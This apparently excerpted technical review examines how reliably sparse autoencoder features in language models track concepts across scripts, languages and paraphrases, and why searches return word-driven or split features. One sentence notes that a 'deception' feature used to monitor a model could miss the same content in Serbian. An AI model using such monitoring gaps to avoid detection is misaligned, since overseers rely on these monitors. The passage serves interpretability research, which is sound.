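At the best layer, the similarity for meaning alone reached 0.57, or about 73% of features.

In the last row of the table, two unrelated sentences still share nearly a quarter of their active features, about five out of 22. Some of these are presumably always active, and others may respond to the full stop at the end. So perhaps seven of the 12 or so features that survive a change of script, wording and language are related to what the sentence says.

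Rewording a sentence changed more of its features than writing it in another alphabet did. Karne had already reported this in a pilot study, *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026), with 30 sentences, five sizes of Gemma 3 and wider SAEs, but it wasn't true of every model in the pilot. In the smallest, with 270 million parameters, the Latin and Cyrillic versions of a Serbian sentence had a similarity of 0.50, while a sentence and its paraphrase had 0.60 in Latin and 0.63 in Cyrillic. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the similarity was 0.65 between scripts and about 0.50 between paraphrases. The larger model seems to respond less to spelling and somewhat more to the choice of words.

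Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) report a very different result in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*. They used a program to convert Hindi, Chinese and other languages into Latin letters, and found that the features associated with the original script and those associated with the converted text typically had a Jaccard similarity below 0.3. But they counted only features that fire mainly for one language, which leaves out any feature for a meaning that several languages share. A model has also probably seen little Chinese spelled out by a transliteration program, so unfamiliarity could account for part of the difference. Serbian avoids this second problem because people write it in both Cyrillic and Latin letters.

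The percentages in the table also depend on the model and the SAE. When Karne repeated the comparison on Llama-3.1-8B with SAEs of about 32,000 features, the similarity for script fell from 0.73 to 0.48, and for wording it stayed between 0.4 and 0.6 at every layer. SAEs with 262,000 features on Gemma 3 27B also gave lower similarities throughout. The order of the comparisons stayed the same, so it is safer to generalise from than the percentages.

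### Why the mean did badly in this test

Karne also tried mean and maximum pooling, but only last-token pooling cleanly separated the related sentences from the unrelated ones. Maximum pooling gave similarities near 1, and with mean pooling they varied erratically from layer to layer.

This result probably concerns a different average from the one in the usual search procedure, so it is weaker evidence against averaging than it looks. Karne counts a feature as active if its value is above zero. Activations are never negative, so a feature's mean over a sentence is above zero exactly when its maximum is. If Karne had pooled the activations, the mean and the maximum would have produced identical sets of features, but their results were very different. Karne most likely pooled the internal states and then applied the SAE to the result.

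Pooling the internal states before computing feature activations would explain both failures. The massive activations at the first token can dominate an average of internal states, and they are stronger at some layers than at others. Taking the largest value of each entry produces a vector unlike any state in the SAE's training data. Computing the feature activations first and dropping the start marker before averaging avoids both problems.

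Last-token pooling also restricts the overlaps to features active at the end of a sentence. A feature that fires on the word "ceremony" in the middle of a sentence but is inactive at the full stop isn't counted. The survival rate for features active anywhere in the sentence could therefore be higher or lower than 77%.

### How often a single feature misses

To test how reliable individual features are for finding a concept, Karne took every feature that fired on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase of a sentence, and looked up its automatic label on Neuronpedia. Claude Sonnet, which had also written the labels, sorted them, and Karne kept only the features whose labels describe content rather than spelling, formatting or a particular language. The miss rate is the share of cases in which one of these features fails to fire on another version of the same sentence.

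| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic | Serbian average | Cyrillic / Latin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 21.0% | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 21.5% | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 24.1% | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 30.1% | 1.35 |

The same features missed between 77% and 96% of the time on unrelated sentences, so they respond to something about the content. In the deeper layers, they became more reliable in English and less reliable in Serbian. At layer 53, the average miss rate for Serbian was about four times that for English paraphrases.

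Karne selected features that fire on both an English sentence and a reworded Russian version of it. These features have already survived a change of language, script and wording, so they will probably survive an English paraphrase too. Their English miss rate averages 10% over the four layers, whereas the similarity of 0.63 implies that about 23% of all active features drop out under rewording. So 10% is a low estimate for features that haven't been screened this way.

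The selection also favours English and Russian over Serbian. Every selected feature fired on one English and one Russian version of the sentence, but not necessarily on a Serbian one. If Karne had started from features that fire in Serbian and Russian, some would not have fired on the English sentences, and the gap would have been smaller or might have reversed. Karne warns that the magnitudes across languages are upper bounds.

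The comparison between the two Serbian scripts doesn't have this problem, because no Serbian text was used to select the features. If anything, requiring features to fire on Russian should have favored Serbian Cyrillic, but Cyrillic did worse than Latin. The difference is within the margin of error at layer 16 but well outside it at layer 53, where the 95% interval for the ratio is 1.23 to 1.48. With labels written by a second model, Gemini, the ratio at layer 53 was 1.36.

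Karne suggests that features work best on the kinds of text that were most common in the model's training data. English is the main language of 40–45% of pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, compared with 6–7% for Russian and less than 0.3% for Serbian. A 2016 estimate put the split between Latin and Cyrillic script on Serbian websites at about 70 to 30. Miss rates are higher for the rarer kinds of text, but Karne didn't vary the training data, so this explanation is a plausible guess. Serbian miss rates were also lower in larger models. With Gemini's labels, the rate at the deepest layer tested was 54% in the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3, 33% in the 12-billion model and 26% in the 27-billion model.

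### Labels that hold only in some languages

A layer 40 feature labelled "mice" fires on a sentence about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic when the sentence is in English, Russian or Serbian in Latin script, but not when it is in Serbian Cyrillic. Another feature, labelled "ceremony", fires on the Serbian Cyrillic version of a sentence about a ceremony in Rome, but not on the Serbian Latin version. Neither label would lead a reader to expect these gaps. A feature labelled "deception", used to monitor a model, could likewise work in English but miss much of the same content in Serbian.

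These are clear cases, but many of the misses have another explanation. Karne examined 60 misses by hand. The label described the feature's strongest examples at least partly in 92% of cases, but the missed sentence contained the labelled concept in only 58%, even counting partial matches. In the rest, the feature had fired on the English and Russian versions for a reason the label doesn't mention. For instance, a feature labelled "policy and government" had fired on a sentence about spending money on flood-proof houses and better water management. The failure to fire in Serbian is hard to describe as missing the labelled concept, because the label was incomplete. Karne made these judgements alone, knowing which script each feature had missed, so the 58% is approximate.

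Filtering out features with labels about spelling and formatting is still useful, because it also removes many features that fire on all sorts of text. At layer 16, 437 features fired on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase of at least one sentence. Counting each feature once for every such sentence gives 4,777 cases. The filter removed 150 of these features, which accounted for 3,705 of the cases. The removed features had fired on both versions of about 25 sentences each on average, and the remaining ones on fewer than four.

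Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) found in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* that many features with good labels fire unreliably, even within English. A search over paraphrases therefore has to allow for features that stand for the concept but sometimes fail to fire.

### Requiring a feature to fire on every sentence

Suppose that a good feature misses each rewording with a probability of 10%, independently of the others. The probability that it fires on all ten rewordings is

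0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

A search that keeps only features active on every sentence, like the filter Templeton and colleagues used, would discard about two-thirds of such features. More sentences would discard more of them, leaving only 12% with 20 rewordings. Requiring a feature to fire on at least seven of ten sentences would keep almost all of them.

| Miss rate per rewording | Fires on all ten | Fires on at least seven |
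|---|---|---|
| 7.3% (English, layer 53) | 47% | over 99% |
| 10% | 35% | 99% |
| 14.8% (English, layer 16) | 20% | 95% |
| 23% (all active features) | 7% | 82% |
| 30.1% (Serbian, layer 53) | 3% | 65% |

The average is similarly forgiving, since one miss in ten costs a feature only about a tenth of its score.

The looser rule admits only a few more irrelevant features. At layer 16, Karne's content features fired on about 22% of unrelated English sentences. A feature that fired on a random 22% of sentences would fire on at least seven of ten paraphrases about once in 630 tries, and most such features could be identified with a comparison set.

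Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, used a looser rule to look for features of personality traits in a version of Llama-3.1-8B. They had a large Qwen model write pairs of sentences that describe the same situation with opposite behaviour, such as an extraverted and an introverted reaction. A feature qualified if the difference between its firing frequencies on the two sides exceeded one threshold and its frequency on at least one side exceeded another. The chosen features fired on far fewer than the full 500 positive texts, so a rule requiring a feature to fire on every text would have rejected them. Yet steering with these features usually shifted the model's answers to a personality questionnaire in the intended direction.

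### When the misses are not independent

The figure of 0.35 assumes that every good feature has the same miss rate and that misses are independent. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, show that miss rates vary widely. They compared 148 pairs of texts and paraphrases using a Gemma Scope SAE, in which each feature fires only if its score exceeds its own threshold. Of the features closest to their threshold on the original text, 62% stopped firing on the paraphrase, compared with only 1.5% of those furthest above it. The average across all their groups is about 24%, close to the 23% that Karne's overlaps imply.

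If every feature missed 24% of rewordings, about 6% of features would fire on all ten. If each feature misses them at its own group's rate, about 27% would, nearly all from the half that started furthest above their thresholds. Requiring a feature to fire on all ten therefore removes fewer features than the first calculation suggests, but it strongly favours features with high activations, which are not necessarily the closest to the concept.

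Karne's overlaps support the same conclusion. After a change of script, 84% of features survived, compared with 77% after a change of wording and 67% after a change of language. If the changes acted independently, 0.84 × 0.77 × 0.67, or about 43%, would survive all three together, but the observed share was 56%. Features that survive one change are evidently more likely to survive the others. Always-active features contribute to this, since they survive every change.

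In SAEs that keep only the k largest activations, features also compete directly, and one can drop out because others have overtaken it. Huang and colleagues trained such SAEs on GPT-2 and looked at rare features, defined as those active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs. When k rose from 32 to 128, the share of rare features that survived a paraphrase fell from about 65% to 50%, while the number of features in the SAE made little difference. A larger k also made the reconstruction more accurate, so an SAE that looks better by the usual measure may be worse for finding a rare concept. (Their SAEs read an average of the internal states over the whole text, so the percentages may not carry over to activations computed token by token.)

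In the extreme case, a feature either fires on all ten rewordings or misses all ten. The strict rule would then keep 90% of the good features, and neither an average nor a threshold could recover the remaining 10%. Sentences from a single source can bring a search closer to this extreme. If they are all in Serbian Cyrillic, a feature that responds poorly to Cyrillic will miss many of them together, and adding more Cyrillic sentences won't help, though the feature may fire on sentences in another script or language.

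The good features are also likely to miss together when one of the ten rewordings doesn't express the concept. The strict rule then discards nearly all of them, whereas an average lowers their scores by about a tenth and largely preserves their order. The native speakers in Karne's study corrected 4% of the English paraphrases and 29% of the Serbian ones. At those rates, about a third of English sets of ten unchecked paraphrases would contain at least one that needed correction, as would nearly every Serbian set.

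## Reasoning features that respond to particular words

Ten paraphrases can all express the concept and still share a word, which is hard to avoid when the concept is a kind of reasoning. Many recent models work through a problem step by step in a written reasoning trace before they answer, and these traces are full of expressions such as "wait", "alternatively" and "first, I need to". A feature that just fires on the word "wait" would therefore have a high average activation on reasoning traces and a low one on ordinary prose, as would a feature for checking one's own work.

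*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests which of the two kinds such a search returns. Most of the features they examined fired more strongly when they inserted a few words into unrelated text. None of the other features they examined passed a second, harder test.

### The case for reasoning features

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, argue that specific features are responsible for a model's reasoning. They studied a version of Llama-3.1-8B that DeepSeek had trained to write reasoning traces. They hypothesized that words such as "perhaps", "however" and "alternatively" mark when the model is reasoning internally.

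To choose the words, they compared the traces of DeepSeek's R1 model with reference solutions to the same problems. They took the words that were much more frequent in the traces, removed those that are common in books, and selected ten that seemed to express reasoning. Then they scored every feature i:

ReasonScoreᵢ = sᵢ(near) · Hᵢ^0.7 − sᵢ(elsewhere)

Here sᵢ(near) is the feature's share of all features' average activation on tokens near one of the ten words (from two tokens before the word to three after it), and sᵢ(elsewhere) is the same share on all other tokens. Hᵢ measures how evenly the feature's activation is spread over the ten words, from 0 if it is all near one word to 1 if it is equal near all ten. A feature that fires near only one of the words, such as "wait", therefore can't score above zero, and one that divides its activation equally between two words keeps only about 43%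 of the first term. But a feature for hedging words in general could still score very well.

Galichin and colleagues inspected the 200 highest-scoring features of an SAE with 65,536 and judged that 46 of them represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection. To support this, they steered the model with each of the 46 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. They then tested the nine that raised the score most, plus one that shortened the traces, on further benchmarks. The best result was on AIME 2024, a competition for high-school students, where one feature raised the score from 53.3% to 66.7%, or from 16 to 20 of the 30 problems. Gains on MATH-500 were at most 2.2 percentage points, and some of that may be luck, since the researchers picked the features by their results on the same benchmark.

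They also checked whether the features exist before a model learns to write reasoning traces. None of the 46 had a close counterpart in an SAE for the original Llama model. After they trained that SAE further on both the DeepSeek model and reasoning text, 51% to 60% had one, depending on which they introduced first. Galichin and colleagues conclude that the features come from reasoning training. But this training also teaches the model a new way of writing, so features for the words typical of a trace could appear at the same time.

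### Inserting the words into other text

For Ma and colleagues, a genuine reasoning feature must fire reliably on reasoning and much less on other text. It must not fire on other text that merely contains phrases typical of reasoning, and it must keep firing when someone rewords the reasoning without changing its logic.

They first used contrastive selection to find candidate features. The concept set was 1,000 reasoning traces, about either difficult mathematics problems or general questions, and the comparison set was 1,000 texts from the Pile. They cut every text to 64 tokens, took each feature's maximum activation in each text, ranked the features by Cohen's d and kept the top 100. They did this with both sets of traces for three layers each of Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 3 4B, and for the DeepSeek model with the SAE that Galichin and colleagues had trained, which makes 14 configurations. Eight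 more runs used other models or other scores.

Two of these choices probably increased the number of word features among the candidates. Maximum pooling favours such features, as in the example of the ten apologies. The first 64 tokens of a trace usually contain a restatement of the problem and a plan, and any reconsideration comes later, so a feature for abandoning a failed approach would have had little chance to fire.

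For each candidate, Ma and colleagues then found the tokens, pairs and triples of tokens on which it fired most strongly in the traces, and inserted them into texts from the Pile. There were three kinds of insertion:

- three single tokens, which they put at the start, scattered through the text or swapped for random words;
- two pairs or one triple, at random positions;
- tokens together with the words that often precede them.

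They compared 500 texts with insertions and 500 without, computed Cohen's d for the difference in each feature's activation, and classified the feature by its largest d over eight variants of these insertions. A feature also needed p < 0.01 for the first two classes below and p < 0.05 for the third. The third column gives the probability, calculated from d, that a text with the insertion has a higher activation than one without. This calculation assumes that both groups' activations follow bell curves of equal width, which is only roughly true.

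| Class | Cohen's d | Text with insertion is higher | Features in the 14 configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | at least 71% | 614 (44%) |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 64–71% | 167 (12%) |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 56–64% | 255 (18%) |
| Context-dependent | below 0.2, or p ≥ 0.05 | mostly below 56% | 364 (26%) |

Depending on the configuration, between 45% and 90% of the candidates fell into the first three classes. This is the paper's headline result, but it includes features that responded only weakly. Between 23% and 66% fell into the first class alone. Chance explains little of either figure, because with 500 texts on each side, d varies randomly by only about 0.06, so even the best of eight attempts would rarely reach 0.2.

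In eight of the 14 configurations, the inserted tokens had a larger average effect on the candidates than real reasoning did. At layer 27 of Gemma 3 4B, on the mathematics traces, the average d was 1.47 for insertion and 0.89 for reasoning. At layer 22 of the 12-billion-parameter model, insertion raised the mean activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 that Ma and colleagues measured on reasoning, but the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning. A few very high activations therefore account for most of the apparent match.

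The results also depend on the model. In two Gemma 2 models, 43% to 56% of the candidates responded to insertion, but only 4% were fully token-driven. Changing the score made less difference. When Ma and colleagues repeated one configuration with other scores, the share that responded rose from 90% to 95% with AUROC and to 96% with a ratio of firing frequencies.

The test lacks two controls. The first is inserting random tokens, which would show how much of the effect comes from disturbing the text at all. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, the most effective variant for 70% of the features put the test's tokens at the very start, where activations can behave unusually for reasons unrelated to meaning. The second control is running the test on features that nobody has proposed as reasoning features.

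A feature's response to inserted words is evidence against it being a concept feature only if the words don't introduce the concept. Inserting "Golden Gate Bridge" into a text should activate a feature for the bridge, because the text now mentions it. Inserting "Wait" into a news report doesn't turn it into reasoning, so the test is reasonable for reasoning features.

### How many features respond to a single token

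Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, give some idea of what the second control might have found. They gave GPT-2 one token at a time, preceded only by the start marker, and recorded which features fired in a public SAE for layer 8. They found that 76% of the features fired on at least one token. These single tokens were also a fair guide to how the features behaved in longer texts. The top token was the same for 39% of the features, and at least one token matched for 66%.

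A manual examination of the first 21 features of the SAE found one each for "told", "example" and "recipe", and one for whatever token follows "sorry" or "apologize". A search for the concept of apologizing would probably return that last feature near the top.

GPT-2 is much smaller and older than Gemma 3, and a token on its own is different from a token in a paragraph, so 76% isn't the rate to expect in the other experiment. Still, it makes the range of 45% to 90% less surprising. Sensitivity to particular tokens may be common among features of all kinds, and the candidates for reasoning may be no more sensitive than the rest.

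Dooms and Wilhelm attribute their result to the data an SAE is trained on. The internal state at a token is usually similar to the state the same token produces on its own, even in the later layers. Some tokens and short phrases are more than a million times as frequent as others. An SAE can therefore reduce its total error considerably by using features for common tokens, and they estimate that 35% to 45% of the features in this SAE are of this kind.

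Their remedy is to give the SAE a separate vector for every token in the vocabulary and add it to the reconstruction:

ĥ(x, t) = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x, t) dᵢ + ℓ(token at t)

The vector ℓ supplies what the token contributes regardless of context, so the features only have to account for the rest. In the SAEs that Dooms and Wilhelm trained this way, single tokens activated fewer than 5% of the features. In a blind comparison of 20 features per SAE, a very small sample, the average complexity score rose from 1.7 to 3.0 on a scale from 1 to 5 for one common design. One drawback, according to *Tokenized SAEs*, a forum post on the method, is that between 10% and 50% of the features never fired, depending on the layer.

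A search for reasoning features in such an SAE should return fewer that respond to single words. It could still return features that respond to phrases, because the added vectors depend only on the current token.

### Why a recurring word survives the sparsity penalty

Ma and colleagues suggest a different reason, which would apply even if every token were equally common. They model the internal state during reasoning as

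h = a·v₁ + b·g

where v₁ is the direction of a cue, such as the word "wait", which is present in every trace with the same strength a. The vector g stands for everything that varies between traces, such as the phrasing and the division into steps. It is random, with an average squared length of 1, and spreads evenly over k − 1 other directions.

Suppose that the SAE already has one feature for each of the k directions, so that it could reconstruct h perfectly. It chooses its activations z to minimise

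‖h − Σᵢ zᵢvᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

The solution shrinks every component of h by λ/2 and sets any component smaller than λ/2 to zero. The cue is a single component, so it keeps the value a − λ/2 however large k is. The varied part has a total size of about b, but each of its components has a typical size of only b/√(k − 1). As k grows, most of them fall below λ/2 and become zero.

The paper proves that the squared size of the varied part that survives is, on average, at most b²Ψ(u), where

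Ψ(u) = √(2/π) · exp(−u²/2) / u and u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

For λ/b = 0.5, the cut-off is 0.25b. A cue as strong as the varied part, with a = b, then keeps 75% of its size, or 56% of its squared size. The last column of the table below comes from an exact formula in the paper's proof:

2[(1 + u²)(1 − Φ(u)) − uφ(u)]

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ its cumulative probability.

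| Directions of the varied part, k − 1 | Typical component | u | Bound Ψ(u) | Exact share that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5b | 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.42 |
| 16 | 0.25b | 1 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| 64 | 0.125b | 2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

With four directions, the bound is above 1, so it gives no information. With 16 and 64 directions, it is several times the true value, so the effect is stronger than the bound suggests.

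SAEs that keep only the K largest activations behave similarly. The share of the varied part that survives is at most

K/(k − 1) · (2 ln(2(k − 1)) + 2)

which is about 17% for 1,000 directions and ten active features.

The result assumes that the traces have only the cue in common. If the model also had a fixed direction for reasoning itself, the penalty would affect it exactly as it affects the cue, and a feature for it would survive. The theory therefore explains why a search would return words if reasoning has no direction of its own, but it can't show that reasoning lacks one. For simple nouns, there is evidence that part of the representation is stable. Dumas and colleagues averaged the internal states for "book" over several languages, and the average still represented the concept.

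Under the same assumption, averaging would remove the varied part even without an SAE. The mean of g over N independent traces has an expected squared length of 1/N, so the average internal state approaches a·v₁ as the concept set grows. A difference-in-means vector would therefore also point towards the cue. Ma and colleagues present the theory only to motivate their experiments.

### Counterexamples written by a language model

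That left the 364 context-dependent features. Ma and colleagues took up to 20 from each configuration, 248 in all, and used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to try to refute the idea that they represent reasoning. Given a feature's top tokens and several traces that activated it strongly, Gemini proposed a hypothesis about what activates it. Gemini then wrote five texts that fit the hypothesis but contain no reasoning, and five paraphrases of the traces that keep the reasoning but change the wording. The researchers measured the feature's activation on all ten and repeated the process for up to ten rounds, stopping early once they had three successful texts of each kind.

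The thresholds for both kinds were based on M, the feature's highest activation on the original reasoning texts. A text without reasoning counted as a false positive only if it activated the feature above 0.5M, and a paraphrase counted as a false negative only if the activation was below 0.05M. For a feature with a maximum of 680, these limits are 340 and 34.

None of the 248 features passed. Gemini, which also made the final classification, attributed all of them to something other than reasoning, 236 with high confidence. The eight additional runs gave the same result for another 126 features.

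One of the clearest cases is feature 4010 in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. It fires on the word "I" in "First, I need to", for example in a trace that adds two marbles to Olivia's seven. Gemini wrote a text that begins with the same phrase but then describes wiping crumbs off a table after dinner. According to Gemini's summary, the feature fired at about 677 on both kinds of text. It did not fire on a paraphrase of the same addition that begins "Start by noting the 7 marbles".

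This feature responds to the fixed phrase "First, I need to", which is probably five tokens long, counting the comma. The insertion test likely missed it because the insertions contained at most three tokens in their original order. Some of the features in the context-dependent class may just need a longer phrase to activate, in which case the test underestimates how many candidates respond to wording.

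Feature 14872, from the same layer, is harder to judge. It fires on a trace about dividing 17 sweets between two children, in which the narrator notices that nobody can receive half a sweet. Gemini hypothesised that it detects a narrator announcing the next step, with "I" followed by "need", "should" or "will". In one of the texts written to confirm this, the narrator checks whether car tyres have enough air by looking up the recommended pressure and working out which one looks low. The experiment counts this as text without reasoning, but many readers would say that the narrator is solving a small problem. The paraphrase of the sweets trace is better evidence. It includes the calculation that each child gets eight sweets with one left over, but it isn't in the first person, and the feature doesn't fire on it.

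A search like this shows that counterexamples exist, but not how common they are. In ten rounds, Gemini could write up to 50 texts of each kind, and three successes were enough. If a feature missed a random 10% of paraphrases, which is about what Karne found for ordinary rewording in English, it would miss at least three of 50 with a probability of 89%. But of the 153 features for which the paper gives the number of rounds, 75% needed no more than two rounds, or ten texts of each kind. A feature that missed 10% of paraphrases would miss at least three of ten only 7% of the time.

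The features evidently did much worse on Gemini's paraphrases than on ordinary ones, which isn't surprising because Gemini had information about which words to avoid. A feature can therefore do well on ordinary paraphrases and still fail this test, and its error rate on reasoning that people or models write for other purposes is unknown.

The standard is also very strict, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. An otherwise good feature for apologies would fail it if someone found three apologies that the feature misses and three other texts that activate it. Reasoning may also be too broad a concept for a single feature. For the Gemma 3 models, the top 100 features for mathematics traces and the top 100 for general questions shared between 11 and 32 features. Two random lists would share fewer than one on average, so chance doesn't explain the overlap, but most of the candidates were specific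 to one set of traces.

Ma and colleagues therefore draw a narrow conclusion, which covers only single features that researchers chose by comparing activations. It doesn't rule out that some features respond to both a phrase and the reasoning around it, or that a model may spread reasoning over many features, none of which would pass the test alone.

### Steering with the top candidates

Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma 3 12B with its three highest-ranked features for mathematics traces. They measured accuracy on AIME 2024 and on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice questions in science.

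| Feature | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

The paper describes these effects as minimal changes or degradations, which is too mild for two of the three features. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would give about 25%. A score of 13.6% suggests that steering often prevented the model from giving a usable answer.

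These results don't contradict those of Galichin and colleagues, who used the same steering formula and strength but a different model. That team also picked the features that had already helped on one benchmark, while Ma and colleagues took the top three without trying them first.

Better scores after steering wouldn't show that a feature represents reasoning either. Steering with a feature for "wait" could make the model write "wait" more often. The model might then check its work, as it does whenever it has written that word, and its answers would improve even though the feature doesn't represent checking.

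A more direct test would apply the insertions and counterexamples to the 46 features. Ma and colleagues used the same SAE. Of their own candidates in it, 77% responded to insertion with mathematics traces and 59% with general questions. They don't report whether any of the 46 were among them.

### Varying the word and the concept separately

Paraphrasing lowers the score of a word feature only to the extent that it removes the word. Suppose that a feature fires at strength a on a certain word and nowhere else. If a fraction q of the concept sentences and a fraction r of the comparison sentences contain the word, the mean difference under maximum pooling is

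a(q − r)

For feature A, which fires on "sorry" in eight of the ten apologies, this is 6 × 0.8 = 4.8, compared with 2 for feature B. A's value is lower than B's only when q − r is less than one third.

You can get there by writing concept sentences without the word, which reduces q, or by writing comparison sentences that contain it, which increases r. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang et al., 2026) gives an example of each for backtracking, which means giving up one approach and trying another. "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" expresses backtracking without "wait", and "Please wait by the entrance" contains the word without any backtracking. In the paper's tests, two standard SAEs detected less than 5% of the backtracking after the cue words were removed, compared with 66% for an SAE that encodes whole passages.

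A full test uses all four combinations. For apologies, they could look like this:

| | With "sorry" | Without "sorry" |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | I'm sorry I broke your cup. | Please forgive me for breaking your cup. |
| No apology | The cup was in a sorry state. | The cup was on the top shelf. |

Let m₁₁ be a feature's average score on apologies with the word, m₁₀ on apologies without it, m₀₁ on other sentences with the word, and m₀₀ on other sentences without it. The effects of the concept and of the word are then

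concept effect = ½[(m₁₁ − m₀₁) + (m₁₀ − m₀₀)]

word effect = ½[(m₁₁ − m₁₀) + (m₀₁ − m₀₀)]

Adding the two gives m₁₁ − m₀₀. If every concept sentence contains the word and no comparison sentence does, the usual search measures only this sum and doesn't show how much each part contributes.

The next table applies this to features A and B, and to a feature D that fires at 6 on "sorry" only when the word is part of an apology.

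| Feature | m₁₁ | m₁₀ | m₀₁ | m₀₀ | Usual difference | Concept effect | Word effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ("sorry" anywhere) | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| B (every apology) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| D ("sorry" in an apology) | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

The usual difference ranks A and D far above B. The concept effect rules out A but still ranks D above B, even though D misses every apology without the word. A stricter score subtracts the higher of m₀₁ and m₀₀ from the lower of m₁₁ and m₁₀, which gives 2 for B, 0 for D and −6 for A.

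D never fires on sentences that contain the word without the concept, like the difficult negatives in *AxBench*, so testing it on them would not have exposed the problem. Its misses appear only on apologies that don't contain "sorry".

To find which words to vary in such a test, a researcher can run a first search and list the tokens and phrases on which each top feature fires most strongly. They can then write new sentences for the four combinations. The list should include phrases of more than three tokens, as feature 4010 shows. It also helps to write a fixed number of sentences and report how many the feature gets wrong, instead of stopping at the third failure. If a feature doesn't fire on any of 100 varied sentences that contain the word without the concept, its true rate of false positives on such sentences is probably below 3%.

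Some concepts are hard to express without particular words. Backtracking doesn't require the word "wait", but a first-person plan usually needs something like "I will" or "I should", and a paraphrase without it may no longer be a plan. If a feature doesn't activate on such a paraphrase, researchers have to check that the sentence still expresses the concept before counting this as a failure.

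## One concept spread over several features: coffee and first letters

Even a search that perfectly separates the word from the concept can go wrong, because the SAE may have no single feature for the concept. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) looked for coffee features in Llama-3.1-8B. They used a public set of SAEs, one for each of the model's 32 layers, with 32,768 features each. They found more than 150 features whose automatic labels mention coffee. Five of these are in layer 18, so they belong to the same SAE.

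### Five coffee features in one layer

To test whether each of the five features covers a different part of the subject, Ronge and colleagues chose ten words or phrases to fit each label. The list for drinks includes "Espresso" and "Merlot", the one for cafés "Barista" and "Latte art", and the one for cultural significance "Espresso diplomacy". They divided each feature's activations by its maximum, rescaled them again within each list, and added them up over the ten terms. Each column below is one list, with each feature's value on its own list in bold.

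| Feature and subject of its label | Drinks | Coffee terms | Experiences | Cafés | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7546, drinks, particularly wine and coffee | **0.48** | 0 | 1.12 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| 9463, coffee and related terms | 1.89 | **2.02** | 1.45 | 2.50 | 4.16 |
| 15276, coffee-related experiences | 3.38 | 1.81 | **0.86** | 2.43 | 2.68 |
| 17350, cafés and coffee culture | 2.58 | 1.15 | 1.81 | **4.18** | 3.35 |
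| 28590, coffee's cultural significance | 0 | 1.69 | 0.33 | 0.96 | **1.09** |

Every feature responded to at least four of the five lists. If the labels were accurate, the bold value in each column would be the highest. It is the highest in only two columns, and chance would give one on average. Ronge and colleagues conclude that the labels don't help tell the features apart.

The features may differ more than this suggests, because the test used isolated words chosen to fit labels that may be wrong. For example, feature 7546 doesn't fire on "coffee" alone, but it fires on what follows "cup of" or "drank", including in "cup of poison". A list of drinks was unlikely to reveal this.

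The table also shows how much the result of a search can depend on which side of coffee the sentences describe. Three different features come first on at least one list. A concept set about cafés would favour feature 17350, while one about coffee and society would favour 9463. (A real search would use the original activations, so the winners might be different ones.)

The coffins in the title come from feature 30028 of another SAE, in layer 29. The feature is labelled "references to coffee", but it fires on the token "coff", in "coffin" as well as in "coffee". When Ronge and colleagues steered against it, the model completed a sentence about a funeral with "casket" instead of "coffin". Features in layers 6 and 19 have the same label but behave differently. Most sentences about coffee contain the word, so this feature would score well in a search, and only a comparison set that mentions coffins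 would show that it fires on them too.

### What splitting does to the average

In feature splitting, one feature in a small SAE corresponds to several narrower features in a larger SAE. Ronge and colleagues cite an example from Templeton and colleagues' three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet. The smallest had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven.

Splitting a concept over several features lowers the average activation of each one. Suppose ten sentences are about coffee, and five narrow features each fire at 5 on a different pair of them. Each narrow feature averages 5 × 2/10 = 1.0. A general food and drink feature that fires at 2 on all ten sentences averages 2.0 and ranks first, although it isn't specific to coffee.

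| Score | Each narrow coffee feature | Food and drink | Sum of the five narrow features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average on coffee sentences | 1.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Difference from neutral sentences | 1.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Difference from sentences about other food and drink | 1.0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Share of coffee sentences on which it fires | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If n features divide a concept equally and each fires at strength a on its share of the sentences, each averages a/n. A broader feature that fires at g on every sentence has a higher average than any of them when n is greater than a/g. Here a/g is 2.5, so splitting coffee into three features would have been enough. With eleven features, as for San Francisco, each would average 0.45.

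The scores that removed word features from the ten apologies don't solve this. AUROC against neutral sentences is 0.6 for a narrow feature and 1.0 for the general food-and-drink feature, and a rule that a feature must fire on seven of ten sentences rejects all five narrow ones. A closer comparison set, made of sentences about tea and soup, does help. It reduces the general feature's difference to zero and leaves each narrow feature's difference at 1.0, so a researcher will at least see the narrow features.

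### Why "starts with S" misses "short"

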